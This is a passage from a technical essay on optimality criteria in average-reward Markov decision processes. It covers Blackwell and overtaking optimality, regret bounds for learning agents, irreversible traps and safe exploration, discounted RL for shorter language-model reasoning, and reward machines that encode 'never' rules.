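meaning that it eventually stops falling behind by more than an arbitrarily small amount. An overtaking-optimal policy does this against every rival. Careful overtakes Reckless from the first step, and Upgrade overtakes Careful after a billion steps, so this criterion gives the same answer as Blackwell's in the running example.

In other MDPs, no overtaking-optimal policy exists. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, describes an agent that makes one choice and then alternates forever between two states. One action produces the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and the other produces c, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. The first action's total is ahead by 2 − c after an odd number of steps and behind by c after an even number. If c lies between 0 and 2, the lead therefore changes at every step, and neither action is overtaking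 optimal.

If the definition is weakened so that a policy only has to avoid being strictly overtaken, both actions are optimal. Averaging the differences works better. The long-run average of $\sigma_T$ is 1 − c, so the first action is best exactly when c is at most 1. This criterion, called average overtaking optimality, is equivalent to bias optimality in a finite MDP, so an optimal policy always exists in that setting.

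### What the axioms commit one to

Jonsson asks whether some other criterion could be sensitive to early rewards and still always have an optimal policy. He states five conditions on a ranking of reward streams:

1. Raising the reward at some steps and lowering it at none makes a stream better.
2. Swapping the rewards at two steps makes no difference.
3. If one stream is better than another when both are cut off after n steps, for every large enough n, then it is at least as good without the cut.
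4. Putting the same reward in front of both streams doesn't change their order.
5. Adding the same stream of rewards to both doesn't change their order.

The gain violates the first condition because improvements at finitely many steps don't change it. Jonsson proves that under any ranking that meets all five conditions, a policy that is optimal among stationary policies is also average-overtaking optimal, and therefore bias-optimal.

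He also derives the criterion from conditions 1 and 5 together with a compensation principle. Under this principle, fair compensation for delaying an entire stream by one step is the stream's long-run average, paid in the first step. This matches the bias, which falls by exactly the gain when every reward arrives one step later.

Conditions 1, 2 and 5 are enough to rank Upgrade above Careful, though the conditions look harmless. Conditions 2 and 5 imply that if two streams differ at only finitely many steps, their order depends only on the total difference. Suppose we cut Upgrade's reward from 1.001 to 1 after two billion steps. By then it has recovered the million it lost and gained another million, and from then on it matches Careful. The cut version is therefore better than Careful, and by condition 1 the uncut version is better still.

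Anyone who prefers Careful has to reject one of these conditions or deny that the system will run that long. Discounting violates the second condition, since swapping an early reward with a later one changes the discounted total. This is harder to defend when the steps stand for generations of people. Jonsson notes that fairness has traditionally ruled out both a positive discount rate and the average reward in that case. Someone who thinks that gains of thousandths spread over billions of days cannot make up for a large harm on one day rejects the fifth condition. On that view, the rewards should not be added up at all, so changing γ does not solve the problem.

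### Infinitely many states

Blackwell's existence proof relies on there being finitely many states and actions to guarantee a last crossing. With infinitely many of either, there may be no last crossing, and Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that a Blackwell-optimal policy may then not exist. Suppose an agent earns nothing while it works on an improvement, and can stop after any number of steps k to earn 2 − 1/k per step forever. The best k is about 100 with an effective horizon of 20,000 steps, and about 1,000 with a horizon of 2 million. Each discount factor has a best k, but that k grows without bound as the discount factor approaches 1, so no single policy is optimal for all discount factors near 1.

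A Blackwell-optimal policy may not be optimal under the average reward criterion, as in the earlier counterexample. *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming* (Flynn, 1974) also gives conditions that rule this out.

The two criteria can disagree when the running average never settles. Suppose rewards of 1 and 0 come in alternating blocks, each twice as long as the one before. The running average then swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Discounting weights the steps more smoothly, so (1−γ) times the discounted value stays within 0.003 of 1/2 as γ approaches 1. The blocks are therefore better than a constant reward of 0.4 at every discount factor close enough to 1. But the constant reward is better if streams are compared by the lowest level to which their running average keeps returning, which is about 1/3 for the blocks. A finite MDP under a stationary policy cannot produce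 such a stream, because keeping track of ever-longer blocks requires infinitely many states.

### Training language models to be accurate first and brief second

The strict order of priorities is useful when a designer wants one goal to come before another. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that write out their reasoning before answering a mathematics problem. Longer reasoning takes more computing power and time, but a short answer is useless if it is wrong, so correctness comes before brevity.

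A correct final answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Let p be the probability of a correct answer and L the average length of the successful attempts in tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one by one. If each step after the first multiplies the reward by γ, the expected discounted reward is

$$p - (1-\gamma)\,p\,(L-1) + \text{terms of order } (1-\gamma)^2.$$

The task ends, so every policy has a gain of 0. The bias is the accuracy p, and length enters at the next criterion, n = 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful attempts. They assume a limit on length and, to show that such a policy exists, a finite set of policies.

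They also show that setting γ too low can favor speed over reliability. In a small example, two policies always succeed but take between three and four steps, while a hasty one takes two steps and succeeds with probability p. If p is 0.9 and a reliable policy takes 3.5 steps on average, the hasty policy has the higher discounted value whenever γ is below about 0.93.

The experiments discounted only the reward for correctness, and only by the number of reasoning tokens. When the discount covered the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percent. The model sometimes left out required formatting or shortened the answer itself, for example by dropping zeros from a long number. Training also penalised large changes to the model between updates, so that it wouldn't learn to stop early before it had learned to reason.

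The table gives the accuracy and average response length of four models, first without discounting and then with it.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, % | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 → 91.1 | 218 → 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 → 64.6 | 491 → 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 → 81.1 | 125 → 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 → 24.8 | 328 → 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 → 61.0 | 1,134 → 716 |
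| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 → 19.3 | 1,264 → 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 → 29.9 | 554 → 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 → 35.7 | 1,060 → 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 → 59.5 | 737 → 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 → 10.7 | 891 → 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 → 27.4 | 522 → 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 → 34.8 | 798 → 684 |

Responses became 13 to 43 percent shorter. Accuracy fell in three of the twelve comparisons, by at most 1.2 points. The theorem predicts equal accuracy, so it doesn't explain the rises of about ten points on AMC 2023. Ayoub and colleagues leave open whether shorter reasoning generalises better.

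The results show that mild discounting can remove a lot of unnecessary text, but they don't show that the trained models are Blackwell-optimal. Ayoub and colleagues chose γ by trial, lowering it as far below 1 as they could without reducing training accuracy. Among the discounted runs that met this condition, they reported the one with the shortest responses. A γ chosen this way may lie below the Blackwell discount factor, where brevity can outweigh a small loss of accuracy. In a further test with the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, lower discount factors kept shortening the responses but could also reduce accuracy.

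For a commercial system, a γ somewhat below the threshold may be the better choice, because a Blackwell-optimal model would write thousands of extra tokens, up to its length limit, to raise its accuracy by a thousandth of a percentage point.

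## Losses made while learning

Most of the calculations so far assume known transition probabilities and rewards. A learning agent has to discover them by acting, and its mistakes along the way lower the reward it collects.

### Regret

Regret compares the reward an agent collects over $T$ steps with what the optimal gain would have brought in:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(g^*(s_0) - r_t\big).$$

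An agent can have regret without learning anything. In the running example, the optimal gain from S is 1.001, and the four actions have these expected regrets:

| Action in S | Expected regret after T steps | T = 10⁶ | T = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.001T + 1 | 1,001 | about 1 billion |
| Reckless | 0.001T + 1,000,001 | 1,001,001 | about 1 billion |
| Gamble | 0.011T − 9.01 | 10,991 | about 11 billion |
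| Upgrade | 1,000,001 | 1,000,001 | 1,000,001 |

Only Upgrade has bounded regret, although after a million steps Careful has collected 999,000 more reward than Upgrade. For a stationary gain-optimal policy in an aperiodic chain, the expected regret tends to minus the policy's bias at the starting state.

In a finite MDP, a policy's expected regret grows at most linearly with $T$. If it grows linearly, the average reward stays below the optimal gain forever. If it grows more slowly, the regret per step tends to 0 and the policy is gain-optimal. Researchers call such regret sublinear, and most consider it the minimum requirement for a learning algorithm.

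The typical guarantee is a bound that grows like the square root of $T$. Take a bound of $100\sqrt{T}$:

| Steps | Bound on the total loss | Bound per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10⁶ | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 10⁸ | 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| 10¹² | 100,000,000 | 0.0001 |

The last column goes to 0, so the agent has the optimal gain. The guarantee does not bound the agent's total loss, because the middle column grows without limit.

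Learning usually makes the loss grow, although an upper bound alone does not require it to. Suppose an agent tries an action a hundred times, gets poor results and never tries it again. There is a small chance that the results were bad luck and the action is the best one, in which case the agent loses something on every later step. To rule this out, it has to keep trying actions that look bad, at a decreasing rate. Wang and Si cite Lai and Robbins's classical 1985 theorem for the simplest case, where there is one state and the agent only has to find the action with the highest average reward. In general, the total loss there has to grow at least logarithmically in $T$. They also cite an exception where the total can stay bounded, in which the agent knows the list of possible average rewards and only has to find out which action has which.

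These bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1. If a single step can lose a million, the bound is a million times larger, so $100\sqrt{T}$ becomes $10^8\sqrt{T}$. This does not fall below 1 per step until $T$ exceeds 10¹⁶.

### The price of the way back

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer's UCRL2, published in 2010 in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, was an early algorithm with a guarantee of this kind. It keeps a range of plausible values for every transition probability and mean reward, and plans as if the most favourable plausible model were true. The agent collects the reward it expected if that model is accurate, and if the model is too optimistic, results worse than expected narrow the range.

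Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret bound for UCRL2 grows in proportion to the MDP's diameter times $\sqrt{T}$. The diameter is the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. The diameter matters because an optimistic agent has to visit bad states to learn that they are bad, and then get out again.

Suppose the machine in W has a button that breaks it, and a broken machine recovers with probability $\varepsilon$ per step. An optimistic learner will press an untried button if its observations have not ruled out that the button leads to something better than W. Each press loses $1/\varepsilon$ on average, which is also the diameter. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, one press loses as much as choosing Reckless. The learner's gain is still 1 if it presses the button rarely enough in the long run.

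The diameter counts only steps, regardless of what the agent earns on them. If the broken machine still earned 0.999 per step, the diameter would be the same, but each press would lose only $0.001/\varepsilon$. The bound for a later algorithm, Bartlett and Tewari's REGAL (2009), therefore depends on the span of the optimal policy's bias, which is the difference between the highest and lowest bias across states. In this example the span is exactly $0.001/\varepsilon$.

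With rewards between 0 and 1, the span cannot exceed the diameter. Wang and Si give the reason in a proof. From any state, the agent can head for the state with the highest bias. On each step it earns at most 1 less than the gain, so the bias of its starting state is below the highest bias by at most the expected number of steps.

They use a more recent algorithm by Zhang and Xie, which works in every weakly communicating MDP. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret is at most

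$$C \times \text{span} \times \sqrt{T}\,\log(T/\delta),$$

where $C$ depends only on the numbers of states and actions. For the button with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the span is a million. Even if $C$ and the logarithm were both 1, the bound would exceed $T$ until the machine had run for 10¹² steps, and regret can never exceed $T$ in any case with these rewards.

The guarantee also fails with probability $\delta$, and a failure can add up to $T$ to the regret. Wang and Si set $\delta$ to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so failures add at most $\sqrt{T}$ to the expected regret. This requires a fixed horizon. To get a policy that runs forever, they restart the algorithm in epochs that double in length and discard all the data each time. An agent that had learned to leave the button alone would have to learn it again in every epoch, perhaps 30 times in the first billion steps. Nobody has to build an agent this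 way, since the restarts only simplify the proof, but an agent that restarts is still gain-optimal.

### Transient value

Wang and Si then ask whether a learner can keep its total loss bounded. Their planner has a set of candidate models and does not know which one is true, but the same model applies throughout. Most earlier work lets the uncertainty in each state vary independently, while Wang and Si allow it to be linked across states. In medicine, for example, a patient's genetic background may affect many transition probabilities at once.

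Each candidate model has a best achievable gain. Let $g_{\mathrm{rob}}$ be the lowest of these, the robust gain. Wang and Si prove that a learner with sublinear regret in every candidate model is guaranteed at least $g_{\mathrm{rob}}$, and that no policy can guarantee more. They define the transient value of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi) = \inf_{p}\; \liminf_{T \to \infty}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(r_t - g_{\mathrm{rob}}\big)\right],$$

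where $p$ ranges over the candidate models. This is the total surplus or shortfall against the robust gain, in the model where it comes out worst. If there is only one candidate, a stationary gain-optimal policy's transient value is its bias, unless the chain cycles.

A weighted version multiplies the sum by a factor $w(T)$ before taking the limit. Setting $w(T) = 1/T$ gives the average again, while $w(T) = 1/\sqrt{T}$ shows whether the total loss grows faster than the square root of $T$.

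The transient value is at most the span of the bias in a worst-case model, but it has no lower bound. The gain-optimal policy described earlier, which never stops playing a bad action, has a transient value of minus infinity. With suitable checkpoints, the same holds for any weight $w$ for which $T\,w(T)$ grows without bound.

A learner with a square-root regret bound does better than that. Its weighted transient value is 0 for a weight such as $T^{-0.51}$, so its total loss cannot grow much faster than $\sqrt{T}$, although its unweighted transient value can still be minus infinity.

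### A sequential test with a learner in reserve

Wang and Si's own policy keeps the unweighted value bounded:

1. Find the candidate model with the lowest best gain, and a stationary policy that is optimal in it.
2. Divide time into epochs of 2, 4, 8, … steps, and start each epoch by following that policy.
3. After every step, compare how well the transitions observed in this epoch fit the worst-case model with how well they fit a weighted mixture of all alternatives. Reject the worst-case model if the ratio passes a threshold, or if a transition occurs that the model rules out.
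4. After a rejection, run an ordinary learning algorithm until the epoch ends.

In epoch $j$, the threshold keeps the probability of ever rejecting a true model below $2^{-\zeta j}$, where the designer chooses $\zeta > 1$. With $\zeta = 2$, a false alarm in epoch $j$ has a probability of at most $4^{-j}$ and costs at most $2^j$, so the expected cost is at most $2^{-j}$. Over all epochs, this adds up to no more than 1. If the worst-case model is false, the test rejects it after an expected number of steps that grows only in proportion to $j$. The epochs double in length, so the learning algorithm soon has nearly the whole of each one. The result is

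$$\mathrm{TV} \;\ge\; -\frac{2^\zeta}{2^\zeta - 1}\,\text{span} \;-\; \frac{1}{2^{\zeta-1}-1},$$

which for $\zeta = 2$ is $-\tfrac{4}{3}\,\text{span} - 1$. The span is that of the chosen policy's bias in the worst-case model.

This is consistent with the theorem that learners must keep losing, because the benchmark is different. If the worst-case model is true, the agent already has the right policy and seldom explores. If another model is true, the best gain is above the robust gain $g_{\mathrm{rob}}$, and the surplus eventually offsets any amount of exploration. Suppose the robust gain is 0.5 and the best gain in the true model is 0.9. An agent that earns 0.6 per step forever has an infinite total surplus over the robust gain, although it loses 0.3 per step relative to the best gain.

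A larger $\zeta$ brings the bound closer to minus the span, which is an improvement by this measure, but it also makes the test slower to reject false models. The delay does not affect the transient value, because the surplus in those models is infinite in the limit, however far the total falls first.

A bounded loss can also be very large. If recovering from a breakdown takes a billion steps on average and the machine earns nothing meanwhile, the span is a billion, and the agent can lose more than that without exceeding the bound.

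The theorem assumes that every candidate model is weakly communicating and that only one has the lowest best gain. It also requires the chosen policy either to keep visiting every state in the worst-case model or, among the states it does keep visiting there, to produce different transitions in every other candidate. Otherwise, a false model could look the same once the process had settled and differ only in how long it takes to settle. Wang and Si think any bound would then have to include that time.

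### When there is no way back

All these guarantees depend on weak communication. Wang and Si show this with a three-state example. The agent starts in a state it can never return to, where it gets a reward of 0 and goes left or right. One action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other to a state that gives 0. The good action is left in world A and right in world B, and the agent doesn't know which world it is in.

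Suppose the agent goes left with probability $q$. Its regret per step tends to $1-q$ in world A and to $q$ in world B. These limits add up to 1, so under any learning algorithm the regret per step tends to at least one half in at least one of the worlds. The agent sees the start state only once, so any evidence about which action was better arrives too late to use.

The best gain is 1 in both worlds, so the robust gain is also 1. But no policy can guarantee more than one half, which tossing a coin guarantees. The theorem that a planner can achieve the robust gain therefore fails here.

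Sublinear regret is too coarse a standard for such a choice. Suppose there were a third action, known to lead to a reward of 0.9 per step. Its regret would be 0.1 per step in both worlds, which is still linear, so it would fail the standard just as the coin toss does. Yet it would be the sensible choice for anyone less than 90 percent sure which world they are in.

An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its behaviour approaches the best value still achievable from its current situation. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including environments that never return to an earlier state. They conclude that such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, assuming, roughly, that the true environment's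 rewards never come close to the maximum possible.

The agent incurs losses while learning because it has to try everything. For any button it has not pressed, some computable environment is consistent with everything the agent has seen so far and gives the maximum reward forever once somebody presses that button. To be asymptotically optimal in that environment too, the agent has to press the button at some point, unless it loses the ability to do so first. This is true even if the button actually destroys the agent.

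An agent can be destroyed without violating the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. Once its actions make no difference, any behaviour is trivially optimal. In the three-state example, an agent stuck with a reward of 0 forever is asymptotically optimal from its second step onwards. Regret is more informative here because it compares the agent's reward with what was achievable at the start.

The theorem applies to agents that meet a very demanding guarantee, and a designer can avoid its conclusion by giving up that guarantee. An agent that rules out in advance that paradise lies behind the button has no need to press it, but it will miss a good outcome if one really is there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose the action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. It has the modest guarantee that it will eventually perform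 at least as well as the mentor. How safely it explores depends on the mentor.

Much of the literature makes assumptions that exclude the problem, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter think this may have misled research on safe exploration. For example, Boone and Tuynman write that learning agents "should not be punished for ending up trapped in low-reward states", and therefore consider only communicating MDPs. This rule is fair for comparing algorithms, since no algorithm can do well on the three-state example, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether to let an algorithm learn on a working power station.

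### Learning to start well

When the agent can always return to states it has left, it can in principle learn more than the gain. Boone and Tuynman ask whether an algorithm can identify policies that meet stricter optimality criteria, from bias optimality up to Blackwell optimality. In their earlier example, one policy has a gain of 2 and an immediate reward, and the other has a gain of $2+\theta$ and a worse start. The learner knows everything except $\theta$, which it can only estimate from noisy rewards.

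The obvious method is to estimate $\theta$ and return the best policy for the estimate. If the true $\theta$ is 0, the estimate is slightly above 0 about half the time, however much data the learner has, and the method then returns the policy with the worse start.

After $t$ steps, Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, HOPE, treats differences below $t^{-1/4}$ as ties. This tolerance shrinks more slowly than the typical error of the estimates, which is about $t^{-1/2}$. If $\theta$ is 0, the estimate eventually stays within the tolerance, and the algorithm correctly chooses by immediate reward. If $\theta$ is 0.01, the tolerance is still ten times too large after 10,000 steps, and the algorithm recommends the wrong policy. It needs roughly $10^8$ steps before the tolerance is small enough to detect the difference. Boone and Tuynman prove that the probability of a wrong recommendation tends to 0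 at every level of the hierarchy of optimality criteria, including Blackwell optimality.

This result concerns what HOPE recommends, not how it acts while collecting data. It picks its actions uniformly at random forever, so its regret generally grows in proportion to $T$. If W had two actions and one were pressing the button, HOPE would press it on half of its visits to W.

The learner may also be unable to detect when its recommendation has become correct. If $\theta$ is exactly 0, no finite amount of data can exclude a value of a trillionth, for which the other policy would be better. Boone and Tuynman show that an algorithm can stop with a chosen level of confidence if and only if the MDP has a single Bellman-optimal policy, meaning a single policy that satisfies the optimality equations for the gain and the bias. This condition is the same for every rung, from gain optimality to Blackwell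 optimality.

Suppose two policies both satisfy the equations. An arbitrarily small change to the rewards and transition probabilities, constructed with some technical care, can make either of them the only gain-optimal policy. The learner cannot tell from its data whether it faces the original MDP or a version with a small enough change, so it can never safely commit to one policy.

The earlier machine with a fast and a slow policy is such a case. The probability that HOPE recommends the fast policy, which has the higher bias, approaches 1 over time, but no algorithm can certify that policy. Careful and Reckless are much easier to tell apart if the process keeps returning to S, because both actions lead to the same state and their rewards differ by a million. If the process passes through S only once, the learner can find out how much Reckless loses only by choosing it and taking the loss.

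When a certificate is possible, it can take extremely long. HOPE stops when every model compatible with the data has the same Bellman-optimal policy, and it checks this with a threshold on the error of its estimates. Apart from a second condition that is usually weaker, the threshold is

$$\frac{\text{smallest advantage over another action}}{(1 + 4\alpha)(2 + \text{span})},$$

where $\alpha$ is the expected time that the optimal policy needs to reach a suitable recurrent state from the worst starting point. Suppose the advantage is 0.1, $\alpha$ is 1,000 steps and the span is 100. The estimates must then be accurate to about $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, which takes more than 10¹³ observations of every action in every state. A better stopping rule might need fewer, but a slow way back makes this one very expensive.

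### Learning in MDPs with traps

Yu and Heidt drop the requirement that the agent can always get back, and give three learning algorithms for multichain MDPs. Each algorithm starts from a map of which states can follow each action, without the probabilities. It uses this map to divide the MDP into regions within which the agent can move freely, plus states that are transient under every policy.

The base algorithm learns the best gain achievable inside each region. It then decides, for each region, whether to stay and earn that gain or leave for a better one. The only rewards in this second problem are the regions' gains, as in the first of the multichain optimality equations. If the algorithm decides to leave, the agent takes the quickest route to the exit, regardless of the reward it loses on the way. In the reduced example, this algorithm could return Reckless.

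The other two algorithms use the base algorithm's estimates to improve the early rewards. One approximately solves both optimality equations. The other subtracts the estimated gain from the rewards and discounts the results to approximate the optimal bias. It then uses the base algorithm again to choose among the policies that are nearly optimal by that measure.

Yu and Heidt tested all three algorithms on 100 randomly generated MDPs with 20 to 147 states. In 77 of them, the best gain depended on the starting state. After 750,000 rounds of updates, the base algorithm's policy had the optimal gain from about 96 percent of the states on average. The algorithm that approximates the bias did nearly as well, and the one that solves both equations did slightly worse.

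The ranking was different for early performance. Yu and Heidt measured the expected reward that each final policy collects before the process settles in a recurrent class. The two extensions came close to a bias-optimal benchmark in almost every MDP. The base algorithm did much worse in some of them, and in one its average early reward was about −1,380. In that MDP, the algorithm's quickest routes led through states with rewards between −8 and −5 per step, while the bias-optimal policy took other routes through the same regions, with rewards of up to 10.

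Yu and Heidt call these results preliminary, and early reward is only a rough substitute for bias, since policies can settle at different times and in different places. But the results do show that the problem with Reckless can occur outside examples designed around one big loss. An algorithm that was nearly always right about the gain produced large early losses in randomly generated problems.

The extensions occasionally missed the optimal gain, which Yu and Heidt attribute to approximation error. Part of the approximation is a fixed tolerance, and in the experiments both extensions treated an action as tied for the best gain if its estimated gain was within 0.03 of the best. At this tolerance, all four actions in the running example would count as tied, and the agent would choose Gamble for its early rewards. A tolerance of 0.005 would exclude Gamble but leave Upgrade and Careful tied,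 so the agent would choose Careful. With a tolerance below 0.001, it would choose Upgrade.

A tolerance can therefore prevent the agent from giving up a million units of reward for an extra thousandth per step, which none of the exact criteria on the ladder can do. But it also lets a small immediate reward outweigh a small chance of permanent breakdown. Yu and Heidt prove that the policies are eventually gain-optimal if the tolerances are small enough and, for the algorithm that discounts, the discount factor is close enough to 1. They don't give a way to tell when the policies have become gain-optimal.

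The experiments measured the learned policies but not the losses made during learning. In each round, the algorithms updated their estimates for every action in every state, including actions that could not be undone. This is possible in a simulator or with many copies of a system that can be restarted. Yu and Heidt note that a single run may not provide data from all the relevant parts of a multichain MDP.

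They say that requiring a map of possible transitions is a real restriction, though a natural one when a simulator's code shows which states can come next. They add that an agent could in principle learn the map by persistent exploration. However, an agent with only one run would have to enter the traps to find them.

Having the map does not solve the three-state problem either. Suppose the agent knows that left leads to one final state and right to the other, but not which of them gives the reward of 1. It knows before choosing that the choice is irreversible, but to find out which way to go, it still needs a second run or information from somebody who has already been there.

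## Why a rule that something must never happen is not an average

A power station must never leak radiation, however much electricity it supplies afterwards. A rule like this is not about a total or an average. In general, a designer cannot choose rewards so that maximising their average makes the agent obey the rule, unless the reward also depends on a memory of what has already happened.

### Safety and liveness

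Computer scientists who verify programs treat a program run as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction precise in *Defining Liveness*.

A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can fix. Mutual exclusion, for instance, forbids two processes from executing critical sections of code at the same time. If they ever do, the violation first occurs at some finite step, and no later step can undo it.

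A property is a liveness property if every finite stretch has some continuation that satisfies it, so no finite stretch can violate such a property. Termination is an example, because a program that has run for a year may still finish tomorrow.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "visit the petrol station exactly once" combines "at most once", which is a safety property, with "at least once", which is a liveness property. The only property in both classes is the trivial one that every run satisfies.

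### What a finite opening stretch can change

An objective is prefix-independent if its value does not change when somebody adds, removes or alters a finite opening stretch. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) splits this into two conditions and classifies common objectives by them:

| Objective | Still holds after adding any opening stretch? | Still holds after removing one? |
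|---|---|---|
| Never enter a given set of states | No | Yes |
| Enter the set at some point | Yes | No |
| Enter the set again and again, forever | Yes | Yes |
| Long-run average reward at least λ | Yes | Yes |
| Total reward at least λ | No | No |

The "No" in the first row applies to every safety property except the one that every run satisfies and the one that no run satisfies. By definition, a run that violates a safety property has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can put right. If that stretch is put in front of a run that satisfies the property, the combined run violates it, so adding an opening stretch can change whether a run satisfies the property.

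Reckless is such a combined run. It starts with a loss of a million, followed by an endless stream of 1s, so it breaks the rule "never lose a million in one step" but still has a gain of 1. A single violation that leaves the rest of the run unchanged cannot change the value of any prefix-independent objective.

The same distinction exists for numerical scores. *Expectation in Stochastic Games with Prefix-independent Objectives* (2024) lists the long-run average as prefix-independent and the total as not. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) proves that every score equals, on each run, the smaller of a safety part and a liveness part. A score is safe if every false claim that a run scores at least v can be refuted by some finite prefix of that run.

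Discounted sums always pass this test, according to *QuAK* (2024), which describes a software toolkit for analysing such scores. In the reduced example with a discount factor of 0.99, all rewards after the first add at most 99 to the discounted sum, so the first reward of Reckless is enough to refute the claim that its discounted value is at least 0. But no finite stretch of rewards can refute the claim that a run's long-run average is at least 1, as long as later rewards can still be that high.

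### Requirements that suit an average

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, train agents to satisfy logical requirements by maximising an average reward. The requirements are omega-regular, meaning that a device with finitely many internal states can check them on an infinite run. Of these requirements, they translate only absolute liveness requirements into average rewards. An absolute liveness requirement is one that some run satisfies, and any run that satisfies it still does so if any finite sequence of steps is added at the start.

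"Visit a at some point" is an absolute liveness requirement. "Start in a, or visit b at some point" is a liveness requirement but not an absolute one, because a run that starts in a and never visits b satisfies it, but the same run no longer does if a step in a third state is added at the front.

Kazemi and colleagues give two reasons for the restriction. First, adding a finite opening stretch to a run does not change its average reward, so it should not turn success into failure either. Second, no finite series of mistakes can rule out success, so an agent can learn in a single unbroken run. Learning this way also requires that the agent can always get back to states it has left, so they assume a communicating MDP. In such an MDP, the best achievable probability of satisfying an absolute liveness requirement is either 0 or 1.

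This class contains no "never" rule except the trivial one, by the argument about added opening stretches. Kazemi and colleagues point out that any requirement has a weaker version in the class, under which the requirement need only hold from some point on. For "never cause harm", the weaker version is "eventually stop causing harm", which Reckless satisfies because it causes no harm from the second day on.

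The class also leaves out some ordinary requirements on a service. Alpern and Schneider reject absolute liveness as a definition of liveness because it is too narrow, and give the example of a guarantee that every request eventually gets a response. A run with no requests satisfies this guarantee. Adding one request at the start that never gets a response makes the run violate it, although a single unanswered request has no effect on an average.

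### One visit to the petrol station

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves that some of these requirements cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

Their example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. From the road, the car can stay there or drive to the station, and from the station it always returns to the road. Nothing is random. Suppose some reward function made every gain-optimal policy visit the station exactly once, and let $R$ be the reward for staying on the road.

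1. A correct policy stays on the road for some number of steps, visits the station, returns and then stays on the road forever. From then on every reward is $R$, so its gain is $R$.
2. A policy that never leaves the road receives $R$ at every step, so its gain is also $R$.
3. If the correct policy is gain-optimal, so is the policy that never visits the station. This contradicts the assumption.

The proof works for any choice of rewards. A bonus of a trillion for reaching the station does not help, because the correct policy collects it only once. If the bonus gives driving back and forth a higher average reward than staying on the road, the optimal policy keeps returning to the station forever.

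The same example covers a pure "never" rule. Suppose the car must never visit the station. A policy that visits once and then stays on the road has a gain of $R$, the same as the policy that never visits. Whatever the rewards are, if the policy that never visits is gain-optimal, so is one that breaks the rule once.

Prefix-independence is necessary but not sufficient for an average reward to capture a requirement exactly. Le and colleagues prove this with a second example, where the goal is to visit certain states infinitely often and the designer does not know the transition probabilities. One action leads with probability $p_1$ to a place where the agent meets the goal at every step, and otherwise the agent fails permanently. The other action keeps the agent where it is with probability $p_2$, and otherwise takes it through a goal state and back.

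If both probabilities are 1, only the first action succeeds, so the reward for being in the good place must be higher than the reward for waiting. Suppose instead that both probabilities are slightly below 1. The second action is then certain to reach the goal infinitely often, while the first can fail. But an agent that takes the second action spends nearly all its time waiting and earns a lower average reward, so a gain-optimal agent takes the first. The average depends on how often the agent reaches the goal, but the requirement is only that the agent keeps reaching it forever.

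### Giving the reward a memory

The remedy in both papers is a reward machine, a device with finitely many internal states that runs alongside the environment. Each transition in the environment can change the machine's state, and the reward depends on both the transition and that state. The agent sees the machine's state and can use it to choose actions.

For the petrol station, the machine needs three states: no visit yet, one visit, and more than one. It gives a reward of 1 per step in the one-visit state and 0 in the others. A policy that visits exactly once has a gain of 1, and one that never visits or visits more than once has a gain of 0. Le and colleagues prove that a finite machine of this kind exists for every omega-regular requirement, including "never" rules, and that the designer can build it without knowing the transition probabilities. The best achievable gain then equals the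 highest possible probability of satisfying the requirement.

The running example needs only one flag, which Reckless sets. Once the flag is set, every later reward is 0. W splits into two states, one with the flag clear and one with it set, and each is its own recurrent class. The harm therefore changes which class the process settles in, and so changes the gain.

| Action in S | Gain without a flag | Gain if Reckless sets the flag | Gain if Upgrade sets it too |
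|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reckless | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Upgrade | 1.001 | 1.001 | 0 |

If every loss of a million sets the flag, Careful becomes the only gain-optimal action. The criteria on the discounting ladder all rank Upgrade above Careful.

*Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) gives the formal reason this works. A safety rule is prefix-independent in any MDP whose forbidden states form a sink, meaning that the process can never leave them. A run that violates the rule in such an MDP therefore cannot continue like a clean run. The flag makes every violation permanent as far as the reward is concerned, even if the environment recovers from the harm.

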